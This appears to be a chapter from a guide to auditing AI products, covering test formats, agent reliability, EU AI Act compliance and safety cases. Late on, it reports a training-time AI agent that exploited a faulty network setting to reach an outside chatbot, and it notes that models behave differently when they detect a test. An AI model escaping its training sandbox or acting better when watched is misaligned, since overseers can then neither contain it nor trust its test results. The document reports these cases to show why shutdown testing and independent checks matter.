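The answer format can change the result as much as the patient's symptoms can. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the product to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five general models on an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. When required to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care four times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Both recommended it all 25 times when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

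Free text is not necessarily the fairer test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran six models on the original 60 descriptions, rewritten in a patient's style. Free-text answers fell within the acceptable range 79 per cent of the time, and single-letter answers 84 per cent. On the four emergency descriptions, the models recommended too little urgency in 50 per cent of free-text answers and 21 per cent of single-letter answers. But all the free-text answers marked as too low in urgency had advised care on the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24–48 hours". The team did not test ChatGPT Health, so the results do not clear that product. They are a good reason to report a separate error rate for each format, and to include the format that customers use.

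Even careful rewording can alter a case. A doctor checked the 60 rewritten descriptions and found that eight had changed the content or the apparent urgency, so the team replaced them. Without this check, the testers would have treated the models' responses to real differences as errors.

#### Graders that are also models

Free-text answers need interpreting, and testers often use other language models to do it because doctors are expensive. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models as graders, which disagreed on 11.5 per cent of the free-text answers to the rewritten descriptions. A doctor then labelled 23 answers chosen for their difficulty, without seeing the graders' labels, and agreed with both graders on only 4.

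Much of this disagreement came from an unclear question. When the team rechecked 15 disputed answers and asked only what each one literally recommended, the doctor agreed with at least one grader every time. The doctor had often been disagreeing with the official solution rather than with the graders. To validate a grader, testers should therefore ask people exactly the same question they ask the grader, and include a random sample as well as difficult cases so that they can estimate how often the grader is wrong. Preferably, the graders should also not be under test themselves, whereas both graders here were among the six models whose answers they marked.

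#### Repeated runs, failing tools and long sessions

An agent is a product in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a booking system. It may succeed at a task today and fail at the same one tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore ran agents built on 15 models five times on each task. Their measure of consistency is

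consistency = average of (2s − 1)² over all tasks

where s is the share of successful runs of a task. Suppose that two agents for booking hospital appointments each succeed in 80 per cent of runs. One always completes eight of ten tasks and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other completes every task in four runs out of five, which gives 0.36. A hospital can handle the two impossible tasks by hand, but with the inconsistent agent it has to check every booking. A test with a single run per task could not tell the agents apart.

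Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the requests, changed the format of the tools and made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent. They divided the accuracy under each change by the ordinary accuracy and capped the score at 1. Most agents coped well with the faults and new formats, but many did noticeably worse after harmless rewording. Testers who consider only technical failures would miss this weakness. Even a poor agent can score 1 if it completes 30 per cent of its tasks both with and without faults, so a provider also needs a minimum for the accuracy itself.

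Long sessions need a separate test, since an agent may follow an instruction at first and ignore it two hours later. A tester can tell the booking agent never to cancel an appointment without confirmation, then, after 1, 50 and 200 messages, make the same request that could lead it to break the rule. If the agent follows the rule only in short sessions, the provider can limit session length or repeat the instruction automatically.

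Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that language models also behave differently when they detect a test. Newer models more often classify their input as a likely test, so good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### From stress-test failures to failures in use

Testers choose difficult conditions far more often than these occur, so the failure rate in a stress test is usually much higher than in ordinary use. To estimate the rate in use, they apply the same weighting by frequency as for a sample with extra critical cases:

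failure rate in use = Σ (share of cases × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose that a tester collects 100 collapsed lungs in each of three conditions for the X-ray software.

| Condition | Missed in the test | Share of cases in the hospital | Contribution to the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Bedside, patient straight | 15% | 8% | 1.2% |
| Bedside, patient turned | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |

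The software misses 56 of the 300 test cases, or about 19 per cent, but its estimated miss rate in the hospital, weighted by how often each condition occurs there, is 2.9 per cent. The provider needs the weighted rate to calculate yearly harm and the 40 per cent miss rate for turned patients to see where the developers should improve the product. In a hospital where a quarter of collapsed lungs appear on bedside images, with the same proportion of turned patients among them, the miss rate would be almost 6 per cent and the product would fail its overall requirement.

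The weights are estimates, and the table omits any condition that nobody thought of. Auditors can find some of these missing conditions by comparing a provider's claims with the data behind the product. IQT Labs' *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* (2023) describes one found in an audit of FakeFinder, a deepfake detection tool. Its models had done well in a public competition, but every labelled deepfake in the competition's training data was a face swap, in which one person's face replaces another's. Many models trained on these data missed other kinds of deepfake, and the organisers had not told the competitors about the limitation.

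## Checking compliance by tracing each requirement to evidence

The X-ray software passed its overall performance test but did much worse on bedside images. Whether the provider may sell it also depends on legal duties that no performance test covers, such as keeping logs and printing certain figures in the instructions. In a compliance check, the auditor lists every duty that applies to the product and looks for evidence that the provider has met each one.

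Auditors usually keep this list as a traceability matrix, a table with one row per requirement. Empty cells show where evidence is missing, but if the provider wrongly leaves out a whole law, the matrix has no rows for it and the gap doesn't appear. The auditor should therefore ask which laws the provider considered and rejected, and why.

### Which laws and standards apply

Which requirements apply depends on the product's intended purpose and on where the provider sells it. The X-ray software helps hospitals in Austria and Germany find a disease sooner, so it is a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745. The AI Act also applies because the software contains a trained model, and data protection law applies because it processes patients' images. The auditor adds the standards the provider says it follows, here ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for software, and any promises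 in its contracts with hospitals.

The next step is to classify the product under each law, because the class determines the duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes four levels of risk. The Act prohibits some practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems for making intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. High-risk systems may go on sale if they meet a long list of requirements. Some others, such as chatbots, mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves the rest, such as spam filters, largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including the large language models that many products run on.

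A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. The X-ray software falls into the second group. The medical device rules place software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher. For these classes, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a state, has to take part in the assessment.

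In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the new wording, AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or service efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The X-ray provider could not rely on this exclusion by presenting its product as a tool for managing the queue efficiently, because a failure can delay a dying patient's care and because the software is itself a medical device, not a component of one.

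Providers of systems on the Annex III list can also avoid the high-risk requirements by concluding that their system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must document that assessment before sale and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the document, according to the amending regulation's recitals on EUR-Lex. An auditor should read this document first, since the rest of the matrix depends on it. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission has released draft guidelines on such borderline questions, including how much difference human oversight makes.

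### The dates, and the position of medical devices

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, including the X-ray software. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities.

The amendment treats medical devices differently from machines. Products in Section A of Annex I must comply with both their own product law and the AI Act's requirements, whereas most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B and obliged the Commission to write corresponding AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an industrial robot will therefore find its AI duties in the machinery rules.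 Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the X-ray provider has to check both the medical device law and the AI Act.

The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duties it will limit for Section A products. It may limit a duty only where the product law already protects people at least as well and overall protection does not fall. Risk management is an obvious candidate, since the device rules already require it. Until the Commission decides, nobody can write the final list of rows for the X-ray software, so the provider would do well to keep all of them and mark the ones that overlap.

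The Act also allows a grace period. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A provider could therefore release the X-ray software in July 2028 and avoid the Act for a while, though a model that needs regular retraining may not stay unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The provider's lawyers should determine whether a public hospital is such an authority, and the auditor should expect to find their answer in the file.

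### What the Act requires of a high-risk product

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the product itself. The following table shows where an auditor would look for evidence in the X-ray example.

| Article | Duty | Evidence for the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the product's life | Risk management file, including the derivation of the 95 per cent minimum sensitivity |
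| 10 | Use suitable data for training and testing, and examine them for bias | Records of source hospitals, labelling and the division of data by patient |
| 11 | Draw up technical documentation before sale | The documentation, checked against the contents listed in Annex IV |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Log entries with image, score, mark, time and software version |
| 13 | Give deployers usable instructions | The instructions, including known limitations |
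| 14 | Enable people to oversee the product | Design documents and trials with radiologists |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Performance, stress and security test reports |

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for matters such as design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and assigning responsibility. A maker of medical devices already has one, and the amendment's recitals confirm that it can add the AI Act's elements to that system.

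The amendment lets small and medium-sized companies submit the technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, and scale their quality system to the size of the organisation. The documentation must still demonstrate that the product complies. A start-up with six employees can describe its test in two pages instead of forty, but it needs as many X-rays as a large company to support the same claim.

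### From a clause to a row

A legal clause often contains several duties, so a provider can meet only some of them and still mark the whole clause as met. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the product's accuracy and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must give the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, and any known circumstances that may affect it. An auditor can divide these duties into four requirements: the instructions name the metric, they state its value, the value agrees with the test of the released version, and the instructions describe the conditions known to lower it.

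Each can be answered with yes or no, which is the purpose of the exercise. Some terms have to be defined first. Article 15 also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which an auditor cannot check until someone has specified what level is appropriate. For the X-ray software, the criterion comes from the risk analysis, so the row has to cite the calculation that led to 95 per cent.

The auditor then links each requirement to a design decision, a test and a record. The row for the third requirement might look like this, shown vertically to make it easier to read.

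| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal source | AI Act, Article 15(3), read with Article 13(3) |
| Checkable requirement | The sensitivity in the instructions agrees with the final test report for the released version |
| Design decision | Version 2.1 with a fixed score threshold |
| Test | Independent sample of 400 collapsed lungs, of which the software detected 388 |
| Records | Signed test report for version 2.1; instructions for use, page 12 |
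| Result | Instructions: 99 per cent. Test report: 97 per cent. Requirement not met |

A finding needs more than the two numbers, so the auditor also looks for the cause. She finds that a technical writer took the figure in the instructions from a slide about fixed machines, on which the software had detected 356 of 360 cases, or 98.9 per cent. The instructions apply that figure to portable machines too. A hospital that relies on page 12 would expect the software to miss one bedside patient in a hundred, but in the test it missed one in five. The auditor records the requirement, the evidence, the difference, the cause and this consequence, so that a reader who was not present can follow the finding.

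The provider can correct the instructions in an afternoon by declaring 97 per cent overall and giving separate results for fixed and portable machines. It should also change its procedure so that writers copy figures only from approved test reports, and then check the other figures in the document. These corrections do not help bedside patients, for whom sensitivity is still 80 per cent. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, so its row stays open even if the instructions are accurate.

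The software detected 97 per cent of the cases in the sample, but with 95 per cent confidence the test supports only a true sensitivity above about 95.2 per cent. Article 15 does not settle which figure the provider should declare. A careful provider would report both figures and the sample size.

### Sampling, interviews and grades

A matrix for a medical AI product can have several hundred rows, and few audits allow time to open every record. Suppose the evidence is faulty in 30 of 300 rows. If the auditor picks 30 rows at random, the chance of missing every faulty one is only about 4 per cent. But if only one row is faulty, the same sample will miss it nine times out of ten. Random sampling is therefore a good way to judge how carefully the provider works in general, but it can easily miss a single dangerous gap. The auditor should read all the rows connected with severe harm and sample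 from the rest. The auditor also has to choose the rows, because a provider would offer its best ones.

Tracing from evidence back to requirements finds different faults. The auditor picks a test report from the archive and checks which requirement it belongs to. A report with no matching requirement may come from an abandoned experiment, or from a failed test that somebody chose not to disclose. Similarly, a software function with no matching requirement may be one that nobody has assessed.

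Interviews show whether people follow the procedures in the file. An engineer who is asked whether the team reviews every change will nearly always say yes, so it is more useful to ask the engineer to open last Tuesday's change and show who reviewed it. The auditor can also ask two people the same question separately, and should verify any answer before treating it as proof. In the example, the test report and the instructions revealed the discrepancy, but only the technical writer could explain it.

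Finally, the auditor grades the gaps. In audits of management systems, a nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the system works at all, and minor if it is an isolated lapse. The wrong sensitivity figure is a single error in one document, but it should be graded as major because hospitals may rely on it when making decisions about very ill patients. A missing signature on an otherwise sound report would usually be minor. A lost record needs a separate label because the auditor cannot tell whether the provider met the requirement. These grades help the provider decide what to repair first, but they do not change its legal position, since the Act has no category of small breaches that a provider may leave uncorrected.

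### Self-assessment or a notified body

Before sale, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the product meets the legal requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. A company can therefore legally sell software for ranking job applicants that no outsider has reviewed. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may currently need a notified body, and even their providers can do without one if they follow harmonised standards throughout.

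Products in Section A of Annex I follow the assessment route in their product law. The X-ray provider therefore goes to a notified body for medical devices, which examines the AI Act's requirements and the quality management system as part of the same assessment. Bodies already designated under a product law may do this if the state has checked points such as their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment also introduces a list of codes for the kinds of AI system a body may assess. Before signing a contract, the provider should check that the body's codes cover its product.

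Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. The amendment confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add a high-risk AI system, but only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, covering all the AI Act's requirements for the product itself. In December 2026 no manufacturer could meet that condition because the necessary standards did not exist.

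### The presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a product or organisation that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. The burden is then on an authority that doubts the provider's compliance to show what is wrong. The provider can also demonstrate compliance without the standard, but this usually takes more explaining.

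The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, sets out how to define, implement and maintain a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it mainly to Article 17. For the X-ray provider, the standard changes one part of the matrix. Following it gives the provider a presumption that its testing procedures are in order, but not that its model is accurate enough.

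The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave it legal effect in October. The European Parliament's overview, last updated on 21 October, describes all the other standards as still under development. The next table combines this information with a list of drafts from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. The last column gives the article of the Act that most closely matches each subject.

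| Standard | Subject | Status | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Harmonised | 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft | 9 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft | 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft | 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft | 14 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | Draft | 15 |
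| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft | 15 |

The prefix "pr" marks a draft, but a finished standard is not necessarily harmonised. For example, the Luxembourg list also includes EN 18274:2026, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which is complete but gives no presumption of conformity. An auditor who reads "complies with European standards" in a brochure should look up each standard's number in the Official Journal to check whether it is harmonised.

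These documents will largely decide what compliance means in practice, so it matters who writes them. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained that the Commission had not done enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable, given that the standards bodies are private institutions. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. But she stressed that transparency is important wherever private bodies design measures that give effect to EU law, and suggested ways the Commission could encourage them to be more open.

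The decision leaves the complainant with little legal basis, but the worry behind the complaint is reasonable. If a standard omits a threshold or a sampling method, an outsider would like to know whether the experts thought it unworkable or companies in the working group objected to the cost. CEN-CENELEC point out that their enquiry stage is open to all national members and stakeholders. A patients' association can comment then, but it needs someone with the time and technical knowledge to read several hundred pages of drafts.

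### A trial of a certification catalogue

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, researchers in Graz tried this approach on the emotion recognition software in RIOT, an art installation from 2018. They attempted to certify the software using a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. In the installation, a visitor watches a film about a riot while a webcam photographs their face at intervals. The software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, which determines how the film continues.

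The researchers first described the system and its life cycle, then rated how much protection people needed in six areas. They rated fairness, reliability, data protection, and autonomy and control as medium, and transparency and safety as low, because a wrong guess about a visitor's mood would do little more than spoil the film. They then examined reliability and fairness in detail. They judged that the system worked well enough within its limited purpose and could pass certification for reliability after more robustness tests and better documentation. For fairness, they found no measures and no definition of the groups to compare, and considered certification impossible without substantial further work.

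The researchers did not examine the other four areas in detail, and their result does not show whether the system would comply with the law. The artists had not disclosed which model the installation used, so the researchers assumed it was the standard one from EmoPy, a free software package. The development team had dispersed years earlier, and its lead developer answered questions but could no longer supply every detail. Some gaps in the records therefore remained, whereas in an ordinary audit the auditors would ask about them, get an answer and perhaps prompt an improvement.

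The trial is a weaker test of the catalogue than its step-by-step method suggests. The researchers picked a system that nobody had built for certification, which caused some of the obstacles they met. Their assumption about the model would be unacceptable in a real audit, because the certificate might then describe a product that no one had installed. Their observations on the catalogue apply more widely. It was thorough, but it took a long time, contained near-duplicate questions and gave little guidance on how to answer them. It also relied entirely on documentation and never required auditors to examine the code. An auditor using such a catalogue for the X-ray software could find a complete row for the declared sensitivity without running the model.

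The example also shows that two classifications of the same product can disagree. The catalogue gave a medium rating because an art installation can do only limited damage. Annex III of the AI Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, so a company that put this software on the market could face the full set of requirements. The auditor has to record both results and must not use the milder one to reduce the legal duties.

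### What happened to New York's audit law

New York City has more practical experience with a compulsory AI audit than the EU has. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75.

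The study *Null Compliance* (2024) looked for these summaries and notices on employers' websites and found few. This does not establish that most employers broke the law, because the law applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. If five out of 100 employers have published an audit, the rate of compliance is 5 per cent if all 100 use a tool that falls under the law, and 100 per cent if only those five do. An outsider cannot tell which rate is correct, because an employer who decides that the law does not apply has nothing to publish. The study's title refers to this situation, where the absence of an audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation.

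A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed companies that the department had already checked and found many more potential violations than it had. They called the violations potential because they, too, lacked the information to determine whether the law covered each tool.

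The weak point was the first step of the compliance check, where someone decides whether the law applies. The AI Act handles this step somewhat better. A provider who declares a listed use harmless has to document the reasons and register the system, which gives authorities a list of the companies that made this claim. But an authority still has to read the reasons, and a provider who never considers the Act will not appear on the list.

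### Documents or tested quality

A matrix can be complete even when the product is poor. Nessler and colleagues made this objection to the 2023 draft of the AI Act, which in their view demanded a huge volume of documentation but failed to define any testable level of quality. The draft required "sufficiently representative" test data, a phrase they consider meaningless without a test on fresh random samples. They considered logging and human oversight important but secondary to such a test. They also warned that an inadequate assessment may be worse than none, because it creates unearned trust in the product.

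Defenders of the Act can reply that no legislature could set the right numerical thresholds. A sensitivity of 95 per cent may be enough for software that sorts a queue of images if a radiologist reads them all, but much too low for software that sends patients home unseen. The figure has no obvious meaning for a tool that ranks job applicants. Thresholds depend on the use, so they belong in each product's risk file, and the methods belong in standards, which experts can revise faster than parliaments can amend a law.

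The final text of the Act supports this reply on thresholds. Article 9 requires providers to test before sale, against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The Act therefore requires a testable level but lets the provider choose it. The X-ray provider must be able to show an auditor that it set the figure of 95 per cent before the test and that the software reached it. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained this requirement in almost the same words, so the complaint was too sweeping even when Nessler and colleagues made it.

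The criticism is right about method. The tolerable number of missed cases depends on the use, but every use needs a fresh random sample, so differences between uses cannot explain why the Act omits this requirement. The final text calls for test data that allow an independent evaluation, but it doesn't mention random sampling or a level of confidence. It also doesn't require a definition of the application domain from which someone could draw cases. A provider could set a minimum sensitivity of 70 per cent, test the model on 20 hand-picked images that it had used for every earlier version, and enter a document in each cell of the matrix. An auditor would have to argue from words such as "appropriate" and "representative" that this was insufficient.

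Standards may close the gap, and the draft on evaluating computer vision is the most relevant to the X-ray software. But the only standard with legal effect so far covers management procedures, the part of the Act that Nessler and colleagues thought was already too extensive. New York's law is similar in that it sets no minimum for the result, although it prescribes exactly what the auditor must calculate, which is more than the AI Act does. It would not stop an employer that published an impact ratio of 0.4 from continuing to use the tool.

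How much this matters depends on who carries out the assessment. A notified body can reject the 20 hand-picked images, and the medical device rules separately require clinical evidence that the X-ray software works. A provider of hiring software assesses itself, so its own staff may be the only people who question the evidence before release. An auditor working for a customer can add rows to the contract's criteria for a random sample, a defined domain and a confidence level. If the provider fails to meet these criteria, the auditor should report a breach of the contract, not of the AI Act.

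## Checking safety and cybersecurity

The X-ray software could meet every performance requirement and still put patients in danger. An accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but the harm from each mistake depends on how the whole system responds.

Suppose a hospital uses a version that detects 90 per cent of collapsed lungs. Its radiologists read every image, and a limit on overtaking keeps waits short, so only one miss in 100 causes serious harm. With 1,000 cases a year, the version misses 100, and about one patient is seriously harmed. Another hospital, also with 1,000 cases a year, uses a version that detects 99 per cent and misses only ten, but its radiologists read only the marked images. If one in four of those misses causes serious harm, two or three patients are seriously harmed each year, even though the model detects more cases.

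*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from driving. A car's model may recognise a sign correctly but get its position wrong, so the car stops abruptly on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit. A test that only counted recognised signs would miss this error.

### What the ordinary queue protects

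The most important safety measure in the X-ray example lies outside the model. An unmarked image stays in the ordinary queue, so a radiologist finds the collapsed lung late instead of never. The delay depends on how many images overtake it:

wait = a / (r − m)

where a is the number of images already ahead, r the number that the radiologists read per hour, and m the number of new images per hour that go in front. Suppose that ten images are ahead, the radiologists read 20 an hour and 18 new ones arrive. The software normally marks about two of those 18.

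| Situation | Wait for the missed image |
|---|---|
| No software, radiologists read in order of arrival | 30 minutes |
| Software works normally but misses this case | 33 minutes |
| Faulty model marks every image that arrives later | 5 hours |
| Same fault, but nothing newer can overtake an image that has waited an hour | 84 minutes |
| Radiologists read only marked images | No reading |

In normal operation, a patient whose case the model misses waits three minutes longer than in the old queue. The limit on overtaking matters when the model fails badly. After an hour, eight images are still ahead of the patient's, and the radiologists need another 24 minutes to read them.

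Because unmarked images rarely turn out to be urgent, managers may decide that radiologists can skip them. In a hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year, radiologists would then read about 44,000 fewer. But if one miss in four then caused serious harm, the software could miss at most four of the year's 1,000 collapsed lungs without exceeding the provider's limit of one serious harm a year. The minimum sensitivity would rise from 95 to 99.6 per cent, and to support that figure, a tester would have to show that the software detected about 750 collapsed lungs without a single miss.

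The change would be unsafe even with a perfect model, because the software looks only for collapsed lungs and doctors order chest X-rays for many other reasons. Nobody would see pneumonia or a tumour on an unmarked image. An auditor should check that the risk management file lists reading every image as a protective measure and that the instructions require it. The auditor should also ask how the provider would find out if a hospital stopped reading every image. For example, the software could report each month how many unmarked images nobody had opened within a day.

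### Testing the measures while the model fails

For each hazard in the file, the auditor looks up the protective measure and checks that it still works when the model fails. To simulate a failure, a tester can replace the model with a small program that gives wrong answers on purpose, then replay a busy night's images. If the replacement never marks anything, the queue stays in order of arrival. The worst replacement marks every image except those with a collapsed lung, which sends the sickest patients to the back. If their images still reach a radiologist within the time the provider promised, the limit on overtaking works independently of the model.

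Such a test can also expose measures that fail when the model does. If one program both computes the scores and enforces the limit, a crash stops both. The provider can avoid this by enforcing the limit in the part of the software that manages the queue.

Input checks keep unsuitable images, such as X-rays of children, away from the model. The tester has to count wrong rejections and find out where rejected images go. A rejected image should stay in the ordinary queue with a visible label. If the software instead puts it in an error folder that no radiologist opens, the check has created a new hazard. The tester should also submit images with no age recorded, because a check that relies on the patient's date of birth may let them through.

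The provider can also set an uncertainty limit, for instance by labelling images "uncertain" if their scores fall just below the threshold. Suppose that 9 of the 12 collapsed lungs that the software missed in its main test would have received this label. The other three had clearly low scores, so such patients depend on the ordinary queue alone. The tester also has to count the healthy images that receive the label, because radiologists will soon ignore it if it appears on a third of all images. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), an audit catalogue from Fraunhofer, treats intercepting model errors and estimating uncertainty as separate risk areas. This is sensible, because a product may reject bad inputs reliably and still give useless uncertainty figures.

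If the scoring stops, the product should list images in order of arrival and tell the radiologists. A tester stops the scoring in the middle of a simulated busy night, checks the order, then restarts the scoring and looks for images that the software lost or scored twice. This fallback is only as safe as the old queue if the hospital still has as many radiologists as it did before buying the software. If managers have since reduced the night staff, patients may wait for hours, so the auditor should ask for current staffing figures.

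A shutdown test should measure the whole time from the start of a fault to its end. The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI that shows why. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine it three minutes later. The company still took two and a half hours to stop the job, so faster detection would have saved 15 minutes at most.

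OpenAI has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the control breaks down, output from the most advanced models stops. An auditor would also want to measure how long staff take to give the order. Stopping is a safe response here, as it is for the X-ray software, but a car on a motorway has to reach a safe place before it stops.

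### The safety case

Engineers write a safety case to explain why a product is safe enough, since successful tests alone do not explain this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry.

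A safety case starts with a claim about the whole product. Its writers divide that claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. Many draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of diagram symbols, including ones for assumptions and context. The following table contains a short safety case for the X-ray software. Its claim covers only images from fixed machines, because the software performed too poorly on bedside images.

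| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a hospital with 1,000 collapsed lungs a year on images from fixed machines, version 2.1 leads to at most one serious harm a year on average |
| Sub-claim 1 | The software misses at most 30 of the 1,000 |
| Evidence | It detected 356 of 360 such cases in an independent sample, which supports a sensitivity above 97 per cent |
| Sub-claim 2 | At most one miss in 50 causes serious harm, because a radiologist soon reads every unmarked image |
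| Evidence | Doctors' estimate of harm by length of delay; replay of a busy night with the limit on overtaking |
| Objection | Night staff may leave unmarked images until the morning |

If both sub-claims are true, the expected harm is 30/50, or 0.6 a year, and the claim follows. The objection would defeat this argument because, if night staff skip unmarked images, a patient may wait eight hours and the estimate of one in 50 no longer applies, even though every test result is still correct. The replay can't rule this out because it shows when an image reaches the front of the queue, but not when somebody opens it. To answer the objection, the provider needs viewing times from working hospitals.

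Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that cites evidence for the claim that an AI system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In the X-ray case, that argument would be the multiplication and the reasons for believing that both factors hold in the same hospital.

### AMLAS and the safety standards

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from the University of York, is an established method for the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents the first version, and a later journal article by Paterson and colleagues describes the method's six stages.

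Developers first establish what the model does within the system and which safety requirements it affects. For the X-ray software, one such requirement is that patients with a collapsed lung reach a radiologist early. The developers then translate the safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as a sensitivity of 95 per cent, and justify the translation. In the third stage, they set requirements for the data, such as a minimum number of bedside images, and in the fourth they choose and train the model. In the fifth, testers verify the model on data it has not seen. Finally, the developers check whether the system still meets its safety requirements once the model is installed.

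Each stage has a template for the argument, which the developers fill in with evidence they gather as they work. If a result is bad, they return to an earlier stage. After the poor result on bedside images, for instance, they might tighten the robustness requirements and collect more of these images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a model that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake, and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

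AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, and Paterson and colleagues place large language models outside its primary scope. It also covers only the model. York's companion method, SACE, covers the system around the model and has eight stages. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *aaip launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* presents SACE as sitting above AMLAS.

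Carmakers have to combine several standards. ISO 26262 deals with harm from faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing is broken, such as when a camera system does not recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including the safety argument. For AI in general, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes how engineers can use AI in safety functions, or use conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements, so a provider cannot meaningfully advertise conformity with it.

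### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

Developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to adopt safety cases as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safety cases and a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

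Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write the safety argument after they have built the model, when they can only report that they found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests are only one step in the argument. OpenAI's plan to require documentation during training partly addresses this objection.

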